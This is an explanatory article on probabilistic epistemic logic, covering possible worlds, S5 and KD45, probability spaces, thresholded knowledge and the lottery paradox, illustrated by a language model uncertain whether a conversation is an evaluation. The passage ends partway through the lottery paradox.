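# Probabilistic epistemic logic and the knowledge and beliefs of AI systems

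## How do possible worlds represent what an agent knows?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief using formal languages. Its central idea is the possible world, which is one complete way things might be, at the level of detail used to describe the situation. An agent with incomplete information cannot tell which of several worlds is the actual one, and it knows a proposition when that proposition is true in every world it cannot rule out. Probabilistic epistemic logic also represents how likely the agent considers each of these remaining worlds. Economists and computer scientists adopted the theory from philosophy and applied it to bargaining, card games and computer networks. It is a newer and less settled question whether the theory also describes AI systems that learn their behaviour from data, especially large language models.

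Modern epistemic logic began with work by G. H. von Wright in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). It took its lasting form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who interpreted "knows" by means of possible worlds. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Logic* quote a passage from late in his career that describes knowledge as "a dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios", meaning that some scenarios are compatible with what the agent knows and the rest are not. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang 2016) points out that Hintikka never liked the phrase "possible worlds", because the items in his theory could be partial descriptions rather than whole universes. That reading is useful here too, since a "world" need only specify the few facts that matter to the problem at hand.

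### A language model and four worlds

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical parameters, adjusted by training on a great deal of text. From a stretch of text, called the context, the program computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, it selects a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the computation. Further training, for instance on human ratings or automatic scores, shifts the probabilities so that the output follows instructions and answers questions. The program contains no list of the things it knows, so anyone who describes it with possible worlds does so from outside. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the standard textbook, counts even the wires and message buffers of a computer system among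 the agents to which it is useful to ascribe knowledge.

Suppose that such a model receives a prompt. Developers evaluate their models with prompts that stage a situation, and the model also answers people who are really using it. Two propositions matter. Let *artificial* stand for "the prompt looks artificial" and *test* for "this conversation is an evaluation". The model has the prompt in its context, so it has the information whether *artificial* is true. Nothing in the context settles *test*, since some evaluations use perfectly ordinary prompts and some users write very strange ones. Two propositions, each true or false, give four worlds:

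| World | The prompt looks | The conversation is |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | artificial | an evaluation |
| w2 | artificial | real use |
| w3 | ordinary | an evaluation |
| w4 | ordinary | real use |

The pattern matches an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Zoe can hear whether there is a hen in the yard but cannot detect a dog that never barks. Both examples depend on choices made by the person who draws up the worlds. Here, that person assumes that the model always registers how the prompt looks. If that were in doubt, the example would need more worlds, which would also differ on whether "the model has noticed" is true. The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* makes the same point about a puzzle in which children look at one another's muddy foreheads. If there is any doubt about a child's eyesight, the description of each world must specify whether that child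 can see.

### Accessibility and the operator K

A formal structure for one agent has three parts. (Logicians usually call the whole thing a Kripke model. The word "structure" avoids confusion with the language model.) There is a non-empty set W of worlds. There is a valuation V, which fixes the basic propositions that are true at each world, as the table above does. And there is an accessibility relation R, which links each world to the worlds that the agent cannot rule out there. Writing w R v for "v is accessible from w", the truth of a formula at a world follows from these rules:

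- A basic proposition is true at w if V makes it true at w.
- ¬φ ("not φ") is true at w if φ is not true at w.
- φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true at w if both φ and ψ are true at w.
- K φ ("the agent knows φ") is true at w if φ is true at every world v such that w R v.

The last rule contains the whole theory of knowledge. It also defines possibility, since ¬K ¬φ is true when φ is true in at least one accessible world, and so can be read as "for all the agent knows, φ". K φ is itself a formula with a truth value at each world, so the rule also covers formulas such as K K φ and K ¬K φ without new definitions.

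In the example, R links two worlds when the model has the same information in both, so it links w1 with w2, w3 with w4, and each world with itself. R is an equivalence relation, which means that it is reflexive (every world is accessible from itself), symmetric (if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v) and transitive (if v is accessible from w and u from v, then u is accessible from w). As *A Model for Knowledge* observes, accessibility is an equivalence relation whenever it links exactly the worlds in which the agent has the same information, because "has the same information as" has all three properties whatever the information is.

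An equivalence relation divides the set of worlds into non-overlapping groups, called the agent's information cells. Game theorists, following the economist Robert Aumann, usually start from the cells and skip the relation. The two presentations are interchangeable. The agent knows φ at w exactly when φ is true throughout the cell that contains w. The model in the example has two cells, {w1, w2} for artificial-looking prompts and {w3, w4} for ordinary ones. It cannot distinguish w1 from w2 in the sense that it lacks the information to determine which of them is actual. This does not mean that it confuses the concepts of evaluation and use.

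Let w1 be the actual world: the prompt looks artificial, and the conversation is in fact an evaluation. Then:

- K *artificial* is true, because the prompt looks artificial at both w1 and w2.
- K *test* is false, because *test* is false at w2.
- K ¬*test* is false as well, because *test* is true at w1. So the model does not know whether it is in an evaluation.
- K ¬K *test* is true. At w1 the model does not know *test*, and at w2 it does not know *test* either, so its ignorance holds throughout the cell. The model knows that it does not know.

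The truth of *test* does not affect what the model knows. If the developer kept the same prompt but turned the evaluation into real use, the actual world would be w2, and the model would know exactly what it knew before. To know *test*, the model would need information that rules out w2, such as a reliable statement in the context that the conversation is an evaluation, or a guarantee that no real user ever writes prompts of this kind. In this framework, learning means eliminating worlds. The cell does not record how likely the model considers w1 compared with w2, so a model that gives *test* a probability of 99% has the same cell as one that gives it 1%. Representing this difference requires probabilities on the worlds.

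If the model is the only agent, deleting w3 and w4 once the prompt has turned out to look artificial changes the truth of no formula at w1. Fagin and colleagues prove that a single agent's S5 knowledge never needs more than one cell. With a second agent, w3 and w4 become necessary. If a developer knows which conversations are evaluations but has not read this prompt, which a script generated, the developer's cells are {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. At w1 the model has ruled out w3 but the developer has not, so the structure needs w3 to represent that the developer does not know what the prompt looks like. The model does not know at w1 whether *test* is true, but it knows that the developer knows, since the developer knows this at both w1 and w2.

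### The S5 laws of knowledge

The logic that goes with equivalence relations has the name S5. Besides the ordinary laws of propositional logic it has four axioms:

- Distribution (K): K(φ → ψ) → (K φ → K ψ). An agent that knows an implication and knows its first half also knows its second half.
- Factivity (T): K φ → φ. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- Positive introspection (4): K φ → K K φ. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.
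- Negative introspection (5): ¬K φ → K ¬K φ. If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not.

The logic also has a rule called knowledge generalization: if φ is a logical truth, then so is K φ. This rule is much weaker than the formula φ → K φ, which would make the agent know every truth. That formula fails at w1, where *test* is true but the model does not know it.

These laws follow from the truth rule for K, in some cases together with a property of accessibility. Distribution needs no such property, because if φ → ψ and φ are both true at every accessible world, then so is ψ. Knowledge generalization needs none either, since a logical truth is true at all worlds and therefore at the accessible ones. These two laws hold in every structure of this kind, and together they make the agent logically omniscient, which means that it knows all logical consequences of what it knows,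 however long the proof. That is harmless if "the agent knows φ" means only that φ follows from the agent's information, but implausible if it means that the agent has worked φ out.

Factivity comes from reflexivity. The agent can never rule out the actual world, so any proposition that is true at every world the agent cannot rule out is also true at the actual world.

Positive introspection follows from transitivity. Suppose the agent knows φ at w. Let v be any world accessible from w, and let u be any world accessible from v. By transitivity, u is also accessible from w, so φ is true at u. Since this holds for every u accessible from v, the agent knows φ at v. And since that holds for every v accessible from w, the agent knows at w that it knows φ.

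For negative introspection, suppose the agent does not know φ at w. Then φ is false at some world u accessible from w. If v is any world accessible from w, then w is accessible from v by symmetry, so u is accessible from v by transitivity. The agent therefore does not know φ at v either. Since this holds for every such v, the agent knows at w that it does not know φ. Both introspection laws are also easy to see from the cells. Every world in a cell has the same cell, so K φ is true at all of the cell's worlds or at none.

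Conversely, for a fixed set of worlds and a fixed relation, factivity holds at every world under every valuation only if the relation is reflexive, positive introspection only if it is transitive, and negative introspection only if it is Euclidean. A relation is Euclidean if any two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other. A reflexive and Euclidean relation is an equivalence relation, so positive introspection is redundant in the list above. Logicians mostly keep it because people want to argue about it. S5 is also complete, meaning that its axioms and rules can prove every formula that is true at all worlds of all structures with equivalence relations.

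*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) notes that S5 is the usual choice for knowledge. Hintikka required only that the accessibility relation be reflexive and transitive, and he rejected negative introspection. Fagin and colleagues decline to look for one true notion of knowledge and hold that the right axioms depend on the application. S5 is right for the language model in the example because each cell was defined as a set of worlds in which the model has the same information. Whether a real model has the access to its own states that the introspection axioms require is an empirical question.

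### Belief, and how it combines with knowledge

Beliefs can be false, so a logic of belief cannot include factivity. The usual system, KD45, has an operator B with the same truth rule as K but its own accessibility relation. It keeps distribution and both introspection laws but replaces factivity with a weaker axiom, D, under which the agent never believes a contradiction. The matching relation is transitive, Euclidean and serial, meaning that from each world at least one world is accessible. The actual world need not be accessible from itself. Fagin and colleagues give the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. His son is drug-free in every world that Fred considers possible, and Fred may say that he "knows" this. If the son does take drugs, Fred only believes that he is drug-free.

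A language model could be in Fred's position. Suppose it treats every artificial-looking prompt as an evaluation and every ordinary one as real use. Its belief relation then leads from w1 and w2 to w1 alone, and from w3 and w4 to w4 alone. Its knowledge cells are the same as before. At w2, where a real user has written an odd prompt, B *test* is true and *test* is false. The belief is false but satisfies every KD45 axiom. It is consistent, and the model believes that it holds this belief.

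At w2 the model also knows that it does not know *test*, because K ¬K *test* holds throughout that cell. So it believes that it is in an evaluation but does not believe that it knows this. More generally, suppose that knowledge satisfies negative introspection, that belief is consistent, and that an agent believes whatever it knows. Then an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not know φ, so it also believes that it does not know φ, and by consistency it does not believe that it knows φ. Equivalently, an agent that believes it knows φ does know φ (B K φ → K φ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the result to Voorbraak (1993). If we also assume that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, then belief and knowledge become equivalent, and no belief can be false.

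A person who is confidently wrong usually thinks that he knows, and a language model could conceivably mistake a false belief for knowledge too. The result means that no structure that combines S5 knowledge with KD45 belief, and in which knowledge implies belief, can represent either case. Representing them requires dropping one of these assumptions, and the obvious candidate is negative introspection for knowledge, which Hintikka never accepted.

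## How are degrees of belief added to the model?

An information cell assigns no weights to its worlds. *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (Fagin and Halpern, 1994) adds them by giving every agent a probability space at every world. The structures keep the worlds, the valuation and the accessibility relations, so the operator K works as before. The language gains formulas that compare probabilities.

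### A probability space at each world

A probability space has three parts. The sample space S is a non-empty set of worlds. The measurable sets are the subsets of S that have a probability. The measure μ assigns each measurable set a probability between 0 and 1, with μ(S) = 1, and the probability of the union of two non-overlapping measurable sets is the sum of their probabilities. When there are finitely many worlds, every subset can usually be measurable, and μ can then be defined by assigning each world a probability so that the total is 1.

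Write S_w and μ_w for the agent's sample space and measure at world w. The new truth rule is that P(φ) ≥ b is true at w if the worlds in S_w at which φ is true have a total measure of at least b. More generally, the language contains every linear inequality

a₁P(φ₁) + … + aₖP(φₖ) ≥ b

with rational numbers as coefficients, as Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder (2019), in *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability*, set it out. The formula P(*test*) − 2P(¬*test*) ≥ 0 means that an evaluation is at least twice as likely as real use. Conditional probabilities also fit, once we multiply out the fraction: "given an artificial look, the probability of an evaluation is at least 0.6" becomes P(*test* ∧ *artificial*) − 0.6 P(*artificial*) ≥ 0. Independence does not fit in general, because it equates one probability with the product of two others, and a product of probabilities is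 not linear.

A probability formula is true or false at each world, like any other formula, so it can occur inside P or K. In *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, Halpern (2013) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces that rain is more likely than not, but whose record is so poor that a listener gives the announcement a probability below 1/3. The listener's attitude is written P(P(*rain*) ≥ 1/2) < 1/3, where the inner P is the forecaster's. Putting a probability formula inside K gives K(P(φ) ≥ b), which the operator K^b abbreviates.

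The axioms for K stay the same. P obeys four basic laws: probabilities are never negative, a logical truth has probability 1, P(φ) equals P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), and logically equivalent formulas have the same probability. The last law is a probabilistic counterpart of logical omniscience, since the agent must give equivalent formulas the same probability even if it has never worked out that they are equivalent. The system also includes the ordinary rules for linear inequalities.

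These axioms are complete, and Pacuit and Sack's lecture slides *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2009) show why for the case where P applies only to simple factual propositions. With *artificial* and *test* there are four complete descriptions of a world, and every P(φ) is a sum of the probabilities of some of them. Any finite list of probability formulas therefore becomes a system of linear inequalities in four unknowns. If the system has a solution, that solution is a measure that makes the whole list true, and if it has none, a contradiction follows by algebra alone. Completeness can fail for infinite lists. Tomović and colleagues give the example of a list containing P(φ) ≥ 1 − 1/n for every n, together with P(φ) ≠ 1. The whole list cannot be true, but any finite part of it can, so no finite proof can reach a contradiction from it. They restore completeness for such lists by allowing infinitely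 long proofs.

### The evaluation example with numbers

Suppose that 20% of all conversations are evaluations, and that the prompt looks artificial in 90% of evaluations and in 10% of real use. These invented numbers determine a weight for each of the four worlds. The weight of w1 is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

| World | The prompt looks | The conversation is | Weight before the prompt | Weight after the prompt |
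|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | artificial | an evaluation | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| w2 | artificial | real use | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| w3 | ordinary | an evaluation | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| w4 | ordinary | real use | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The last column comes from conditioning. The model discards the worlds outside its cell and divides each remaining weight by the cell's total weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The cell {w1, w2} has a total weight of 0.26, so P(*test*) at w1 and w2 is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The cell {w3, w4} has a total weight of 0.74, so P(*test*) at w3 and w4 is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.

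The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the model sees the prompt, the odds that it is in an evaluation are 1 to 4. A prompt is nine times as likely to look artificial in an evaluation as in real use, so an artificial-looking prompt raises the odds to 9 to 4. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 2% of conversations were evaluations, the same prompt would raise the probability of an evaluation to only about 0.16.

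*Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) applies this construction to whole computer systems. The basic possibilities are runs, which are complete possible histories of the system, and the system has a prior measure over them. An agent's local state is the information it has at a given moment, and its probabilities are the prior conditioned on the runs in which that state occurs. The local state always includes the time, so it occurs at most once in a run, and in each run where it occurs, φ either holds at that point or doesn't. A language model's context is a natural candidate for its local state, but the construction doesn't specify where the model's prior would come from.

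The four weights also determine the developer's probabilities. At w1 the developer, who has not read the prompt, has the cell {w1, w3}. Conditioning on this cell gives *test* a probability of 1 and *artificial* a probability of 0.9. The two agents share the same weights but assign different probabilities because they have different information.

Some disagreements can arise from shared weights and different information only if there are infinitely many worlds. In *Epistemic Probability Logic Simplified*, van Eijck and Schwarzentruber consider two agents who both cannot tell a world where p is true from a world where it is false. One gives p a probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 1/3. The paper proves that some structure with a single set of weights makes exactly the same formulas true, but this structure has infinitely many worlds. No finite structure can do this. Adding up the weights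 over the first agent's cells would give the p-worlds and the ¬p-worlds equal totals, but adding them up over the second agent's cells would give the ¬p-worlds twice the total of the p-worlds. Both totals would then have to be zero, which is impossible because the weights are positive.

### Conditions that tie probability to knowledge

The general system requires no connection between an agent's probability measure at a world w and the worlds the agent cannot rule out at w. *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*, Perry's summary of the 1994 paper, lists five optional conditions, each with the axiom it yields. In the table, χ stands for any linear inequality over the agent's own probabilities, or the negation of one.

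| Condition | Requirement | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The sample space at w contains only worlds that the agent cannot rule out at w | K φ → P(φ) = 1 |
| State-determined probability | The agent has the same probability space at all worlds of an information cell | χ → K χ |
| Uniformity | The agent has the same probability space at all worlds of its sample space | χ → P(χ) = 1 |
| Objectivity | All agents have the same probability space at w | A linear inequality that is true of one agent's probabilities is true of every agent's |
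| Measurability | The worlds in the sample space at which a formula is true form a measurable set | P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) |

The axiom for consistency follows directly from the condition. If φ is true at every world that the agent cannot rule out, it is true throughout the sample space, which has measure 1, so the agent gives φ probability 1. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* explains the intuition that an agent should not put positive probability on worlds that it considers impossible. A language model would violate consistency if it registered that the prompt looks artificial but kept using its probabilities from before the prompt, because it would then know *artificial* but give it a probability of only 0.26.

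Under state-determined probability, an agent knows its own probabilities. Conditioning guarantees this because the agent conditions on the same cell at every world in that cell, and so has the same probabilities at each of them. The formula P(*test*) > 0.6 is true at both w1 and w2, so the model knows it. Suppose instead that the model's probability for an evaluation were 0.9 at w1 and 0.3 at w2. Then P(*test*) ≥ 0.5 would be true at w1, but the model would not know it, because the formula would be false at w2 and the model cannot tell the two worlds apart.

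P can differ between the worlds an AI model considers possible if the model has no access to its degrees of belief, or if P stands for something other than a degree of belief. Halpern gives an example of the second case, in which an agent tosses a coin that either is fair or has a 1/3 chance of heads. P stands for the coin's chance of heads, so P(*heads*) is 1/2 at some worlds and 1/3 at others, and the agent does not know which figure is right.

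Consistency and state-determined probability together imply uniformity, because the sample space lies inside a cell where the probability space is the same throughout. Halpern proves that uniformity is equivalent to Miller's principle when the principle must hold whatever the basic propositions are. Under this principle, if an agent conditions on its own probability for φ lying in any given interval, the resulting probability for φ lies in that interval too. The agent therefore defers to its own opinion. For example, it never gives rain a probability of 0.5 conditional on its probability for rain being 0.9.

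Objectivity is a reasonable assumption for a fair coin tossed in front of everyone. It fails in the evaluation example because the model's probability for *test* at w1 is 0.69 and the developer's is 1.

### An input bit and a fair coin

Conditioning requires a prior, and sometimes nobody has one. Fagin and Halpern illustrated the problem with an example that Pacuit and Sack work through. A player receives a bit, 0 or 1, and nobody has any information about how likely each value is. She then tosses a fair coin and looks at the result. If the coin agrees with the bit (heads with 1, tails with 0), she performs an action. An observer watches but learns neither the bit nor the result of the toss. The four possible worlds are 1H, 1T, 0H and 0T, and the observer cannot rule out any of them before the player acts.

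The coin agrees with the bit half the time, whether the bit is 1 or 0. The observer should therefore assign the action a probability of 1/2, even though the bit has no probability. Whether the formal structure gives this result depends on the sample space.

Suppose first that a single sample space contains all four worlds. The set {1H, 0H}, where the coin shows heads, has probability 1/2, and so does {1T, 0T}. The set {1H, 1T}, where the bit is 1, is not measurable, because the bit has no probability. The action takes place at 1H and 0T, and it has no probability either. If {1H, 0T} were measurable, its overlap with the heads worlds, {1H}, would be measurable too, since the overlap of two measurable sets always is. The same reasoning applies to the other three worlds, so {1H, 1T} would also be measurable and the bit would have a probability, which contradicts the assumption that it has none.

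For such cases Fagin and Halpern evaluate P(φ) ≥ b with the inner measure, which is the measure of a set's largest measurable subset. The only measurable subset of {1H, 0T} is the empty set, so the best lower bound for the action is 0. The bound for its absence is also 0, so the two no longer add up to 1. This structure specifies that the coin is fair but not that it is independent of the bit. If the only possible worlds were 1H and 0T, each with weight 1/2, heads would still have probability 1/2, but the action would be certain.

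Splitting the sample space by the value of the bit solves the problem. At 1H and 1T the sample space is {1H, 1T}, and at 0H and 0T it is {0H, 0T}, with a weight of 1/2 for each world. Now P(*action*) = 1/2 is true at all four worlds, so the observer knows it. The split preserves uniformity but violates state-determined probability. P(*the bit is 1*) is 1 at two worlds and 0 at the other two, and the observer cannot tell which pair contains the actual world, so these numbers are not the observer's degrees of belief about the bit.

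One can go further and give each world its own sample space. The probability of the action is then 1 in worlds 1H and 0T, and 0 in the others. The observer knows only that the probability is 0 or 1, which seems right in one respect, since the coin has already landed.

According to Pacuit and Sack, leaving some sets without a probability represents complete ignorance cleanly, but it also leaves reasonable propositions, such as one about the action, without a probability. Using several probability spaces avoids this problem, but the modeller must then list every measure that the agent considers possible, and complete ignorance about a probability would require infinitely many measures.

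An agent can sometimes make a good decision without knowing every probability. Perry applies the system to the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that hides a goat, say door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the other doors, and he opens door 3 with a probability q that the contestant doesn't know. Conditioning on the host's choice gives door 1 a probability of q / (1 + q), which lies between 0 and 1/2 whatever q is, so switching to door 2 is never worse than staying.

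### Probability relative to an opponent

Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle, in *Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries* (1993), used bets to argue that the right sample space depends on what the agent's opponent in the bet knows. They first let an imaginary adversary fix everything that has no probability, such as the input bit, and keep a separate probability space for each way of fixing it. The sample space at w then contains the worlds in w's probability space that neither the agent nor the opponent can rule out at w. If the agent, using these sample spaces, knows that φ has a probability of at least b, it can stake one unit on φ for a return of 1/b and at least break even on average, however the opponent decides when to offer the bet.

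Before the toss, the player knows the bit but not how the coin will land, so an even bet on the action is safe for the observer even against her. This justifies splitting the space by the bit alone. Once she has looked at the coin, she can offer an even bet on heads only when it shows tails, and an observer who accepts will lose every time. The observer therefore needs the single-world spaces when betting against her. Heads still has probability 1/2 in a bet against a bystander who has seen neither the bit nor the coin. Halpern and Tuttle add another adversary, who chooses when the bet is made, for systems in which the agents cannot tell the time.

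The same holds in the evaluation example, where the model's cell after an artificial prompt is {w1, w2}. Against an opponent with the same information, the model can stake 9 units on *test* for a return of 13, because its probability is 9/13. The developer, however, knows whether the conversation is an evaluation, so at both w1 and w2 the actual world is the only one that neither of them can rule out. The developer can offer the bet only at w2, where the conversation is not an evaluation, and always win. The model's probability of 0.69 is therefore a sound basis for betting against someone with the same information, but it guarantees nothing against the developer.

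The figure also assumes that *test* has a known frequency. If we give up the prior of 0.2, *test* has the same status as the input bit. With an unknown prior π, the probability of *test* after an artificial prompt is 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)), which can be any number from 0 to 1. How often each kind of conversation produces an artificial prompt determines how far the evidence shifts the odds, but the final odds also depend on the prior.

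### Knowledge as probability one

Given consistency, the agent assigns probability 1 to everything it knows, but it can also assign probability 1 to something it does not know. For example, the model that treats every artificial-looking prompt as an evaluation might put all the weight of the cell {w1, w2} on w1. At w2 it would then give *test* a probability of 1, but it would not know *test*, because *test* is false there.

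The converse does hold if the sample space is the whole cell and every world in it has positive weight. If φ were false at any world in the cell, P(φ) would lack that world's weight and be less than 1. So P(φ) = 1 only if φ is true throughout the cell, which is what K φ means. Some simpler systems build this in. In van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's system, every world has positive weight and K φ abbreviates P(φ) = 1. Factivity becomes the axiom P(φ) = 1 → φ. Both introspection laws follow from another axiom, under which any true formula about the agent's own probabilities has probability 1. In *The Modal Logic of Probability*, Heifetz and Mongin (2018) drop accessibility relations and map each world to a probability measure instead of a set of worlds.

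Halpern worked out the logic of certainty, where an agent is certain of φ just in case P(φ) = 1. If the agent has one fixed measure over a finite or countable set of worlds, the laws of certainty are exactly those of KD45, the usual logic of belief. The agent can be certain of something false, but only at worlds whose total probability is 0. If every world has positive probability, the agent is never certain of anything false, and the logic becomes S5. If the measure may vary from world to world, the relation "w gives v positive probability" serves as the accessibility relation. It is serial because the probabilities at w add up to 1, so at least one world has positive probability. KD45 belief can therefore be read naturally as certainty, but this reading treats the agent as considerably reliable, since the agent's own measure gives probability zero to its being certain of a falsehood.

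In some infinite structures, not every world can have positive probability. An example is a fair coin tossed forever, with one world for each infinite sequence of heads and tails. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ. An endless run of heads is at most that likely for every n, so its probability is 0, and the probability that tails comes up at least once is 1. But the agent does not know that tails will come up, because nothing it has learned rules out the all-heads world.

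By the same argument, every other sequence also has probability 0, and no choice of weights could make them all positive. At most n worlds can have a weight of 1/n or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. The worlds with positive weight can therefore be listed as first, second, third and so on, but Cantor proved that no list contains all endless sequences of heads and tails. A countable set of worlds avoids this difficulty, because weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive and add up to 1. This is why van Eijck and Schwarzentruber restrict their structures to countably many worlds. They suggest that readers who still have qualms read K as "almost-certainty".

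Worlds of probability 0 also cause a problem for conditioning, because conditioning on them would require division by zero. A language model that gave w3 and w4 no weight would have no defined probabilities after an ordinary prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a remedy, Popper functions, which assign a conditional probability even when the condition has probability 0. With such a function, an agent who learned that the endless series of tosses had produced only heads could still assign probability 1 to the first toss having landed heads.

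## What does "knows with probability at least b" mean?

The formula K^b φ abbreviates K(P(φ) ≥ b). It is true at a world if the agent's probability for φ is at least b at every world that the agent cannot rule out there. After an artificial-looking prompt, the model in the evaluation example gives *test* a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69, at both w1 and w2. So at both worlds K^0.6 *test* is true and K^0.7 *test* is false.

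When the probability varies across the cell, the lowest value is the strongest lower bound the agent knows. Tomović and colleagues describe an agent who considers two scenarios possible, one where φ has probability 1/2 and one where it has probability 1/4. This agent knows that the probability is at least 1/4, but not that it is at least any higher number, even if the 1/2 scenario is the actual one. Upper bounds need no separate operator, because "at most c" for φ is the same as "at least 1 − c" for ¬φ.

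Suppose the language model knows that between 2% and 20% of conversations are evaluations, but not the exact share. The worlds also differ in this share, and P at each world comes from conditioning with that world's share. After an artificial-looking prompt, P(*test*) ranges from about 0.16 to about 0.69. K^0.15 *test* and K^0.3 ¬*test* are both true, so the model knows that the probability of an evaluation lies between 0.15 and 0.7. If the share is in fact 20%, P(*test*) is about 0.69 at the actual world, but K^0.6 *test* is false.

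### Three other readings

Someone who says that a model "knows with probability 0.9" that it is in an evaluation could be describing the model's probability for *test*, the model's probability that it knows *test*, or their own probability that the model knows *test*. They may not mean K^0.9 *test*.

K^b φ implies P(φ) ≥ b, because whatever the agent knows is true. The converse holds under state-determined probability, because the agent's probabilities are then constant within each cell, so the agent knows them. The two formulas are therefore equivalent as long as P stands for degrees of belief that the agent can fully access. They are not equivalent for the model that does not know the share of evaluations.

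By contrast, the agent's probability that it knows φ, P(K φ), can only be 0 or 1 in S5 if the agent's sample space lies inside its cell, as consistency requires. This is because K φ is true at every world of a cell or at none. At w1, the model gives *test* a probability of 0.69 but gives "I know *test*" a probability of 0. For any b above 0, P(K φ) ≥ b is therefore equivalent to K φ.

Without negative introspection, P(K φ) can take intermediate values. Suppose that every artificial-looking evaluation prompt contains a phrase that real users never write, and that the model recognises the phrase when it is there but does not notice when it is missing. At w1 the model can then rule out w2, so it knows *test*. At w2 it can rule out neither world, and if it still weights them 9 to 4, it gives a probability of 0.69 to its knowing *test*. In fact it does not know *test*, because *test* is false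 at w2. P(K φ) is never greater than P(φ), because φ is true wherever the agent knows it.

The probability that an outside observer gives to the agent's knowing φ involves two agents, one for P and one for K. At w1 the developer, who has not read the prompt, cannot rule out w3. The model knows *artificial* at w1 but not at w3, where the prompt looks ordinary, so the developer gives a probability of 0.9 to the model's knowing *artificial*. The model itself has no doubt about it. These are the values at w1 for both propositions:

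| At w1 | φ = *artificial* | φ = *test* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest b for which the model has K^b φ | 1 | 0.69 |
| The model's probability for φ | 1 | 0.69 |
| The model's probability that it knows φ | 1 | 0 |
| The developer's probability that the model knows φ | 0.9 | 0 |

A researcher who is 90% sure that a model knows it is in an evaluation must also be at least 90% sure that it is in one, because knowledge is factive. Being 90% sure that the model has K^0.6 *test* doesn't require the researcher to be that sure of the evaluation itself. The researcher's probability is separate from the threshold b, and a report about a model's knowledge may need to give both.

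### The laws of the operator

K^b is not factive. At w2 a real user has written an artificial-looking prompt, so K^0.6 *test* is true and *test* is false. The model is not mistaken, because it knows that the probability of *test* is at least 0.6, and this is true at w2. If the weights match the actual frequencies, 31% of conversations with an artificial-looking prompt are with real users.

Introspection still holds, because K^b φ is itself a claim of knowledge. In S5, an agent always knows whether it has K^b φ. By the laws of probability, K^b φ implies K^a φ for every a below b, and K^0 φ is always true. An agent cannot have both K^a φ and K^b ¬φ if a + b is greater than 1, so when b is above 1/2 it cannot have both K^b φ and K^b ¬φ.

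Tomović and colleagues prove that if φ → ψ is a theorem, then K^b φ implies K^b ψ, which is logical omniscience again, now for every threshold. They also prove that K^1(φ → ψ) and K^b φ together imply K^b ψ. This can fail if K^1(φ → ψ) is weakened to K^b(φ → ψ). In a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 loses" has a probability of 2/3. "If ticket 1 loses, ticket 3 wins" also has a probability of 2/3, because it is true when ticket 1 or ticket 3 wins. But "ticket 3 wins" has a probability of only 1/3.

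Conjunction has the same limitation. If the agent has K^a φ and K^b ψ, then at every world it cannot rule out, φ is false with a probability of at most 1 − a and ψ with a probability of at most 1 − b. The conjunction fails only if at least one of them is false, which has a probability of at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). So the agent has

K^(a + b − 1) (φ ∧ ψ)

and, if a + b − 1 is negative, only the trivial bound 0. Shanxia Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, proves the matching rule for implications between bare probabilities: if φ → ψ has a probability of at least a and φ of at least b, then ψ has a probability of at least a + b − 1.

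The uncertainty adds up as the number of premises grows. Five premises with a probability of 0.95 each guarantee only 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75 for their conjunction, and for any conclusion that needs all five. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0. These are worst cases, in which no two premises are false together. If the five premises are independent, their conjunction has a probability of about 0.77, and if they are always true or false together, it has a probability of 0.95. To guarantee 0.95 however the premises depend on each other, each of the five needs a probability of 0.99.

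The failure of conjunction also matters for groups. Write E^b φ for "everyone in the group has K^b φ". Common knowledge of φ means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Monderer and Samet's probabilistic version requires E^b φ, E^b E^b φ and so on, each as a separate condition. Fagin and Halpern's version joins the conditions inside the operator, requiring E^b φ, E^b(φ ∧ E^b φ) and so on. Suppose each of two agents gives probability 0.9 to φ and 0.9 to "everyone has K^0.9 φ", but only 0.8 to both together. For b = 0.9, they meet Monderer and Samet's first two conditions but fail Fagin and Halpern's second. According to Tomović and colleagues, Fagin and Halpern considered their version more suitable for problems in which agents must coordinate an attack over unreliable channels.

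### The lottery and the preface

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, shows that turning high probabilities into plain beliefs can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, each equally likely to win, and exactly one wins. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing, so an agent that believes everything with a probability of at least 0.99 believes of each ticket that it loses. If the agent also believes every conjunction of its beliefs, it believes that all the tickets lose, even though the agent is certain that one wins. Raising the threshold does not help, because for any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction.

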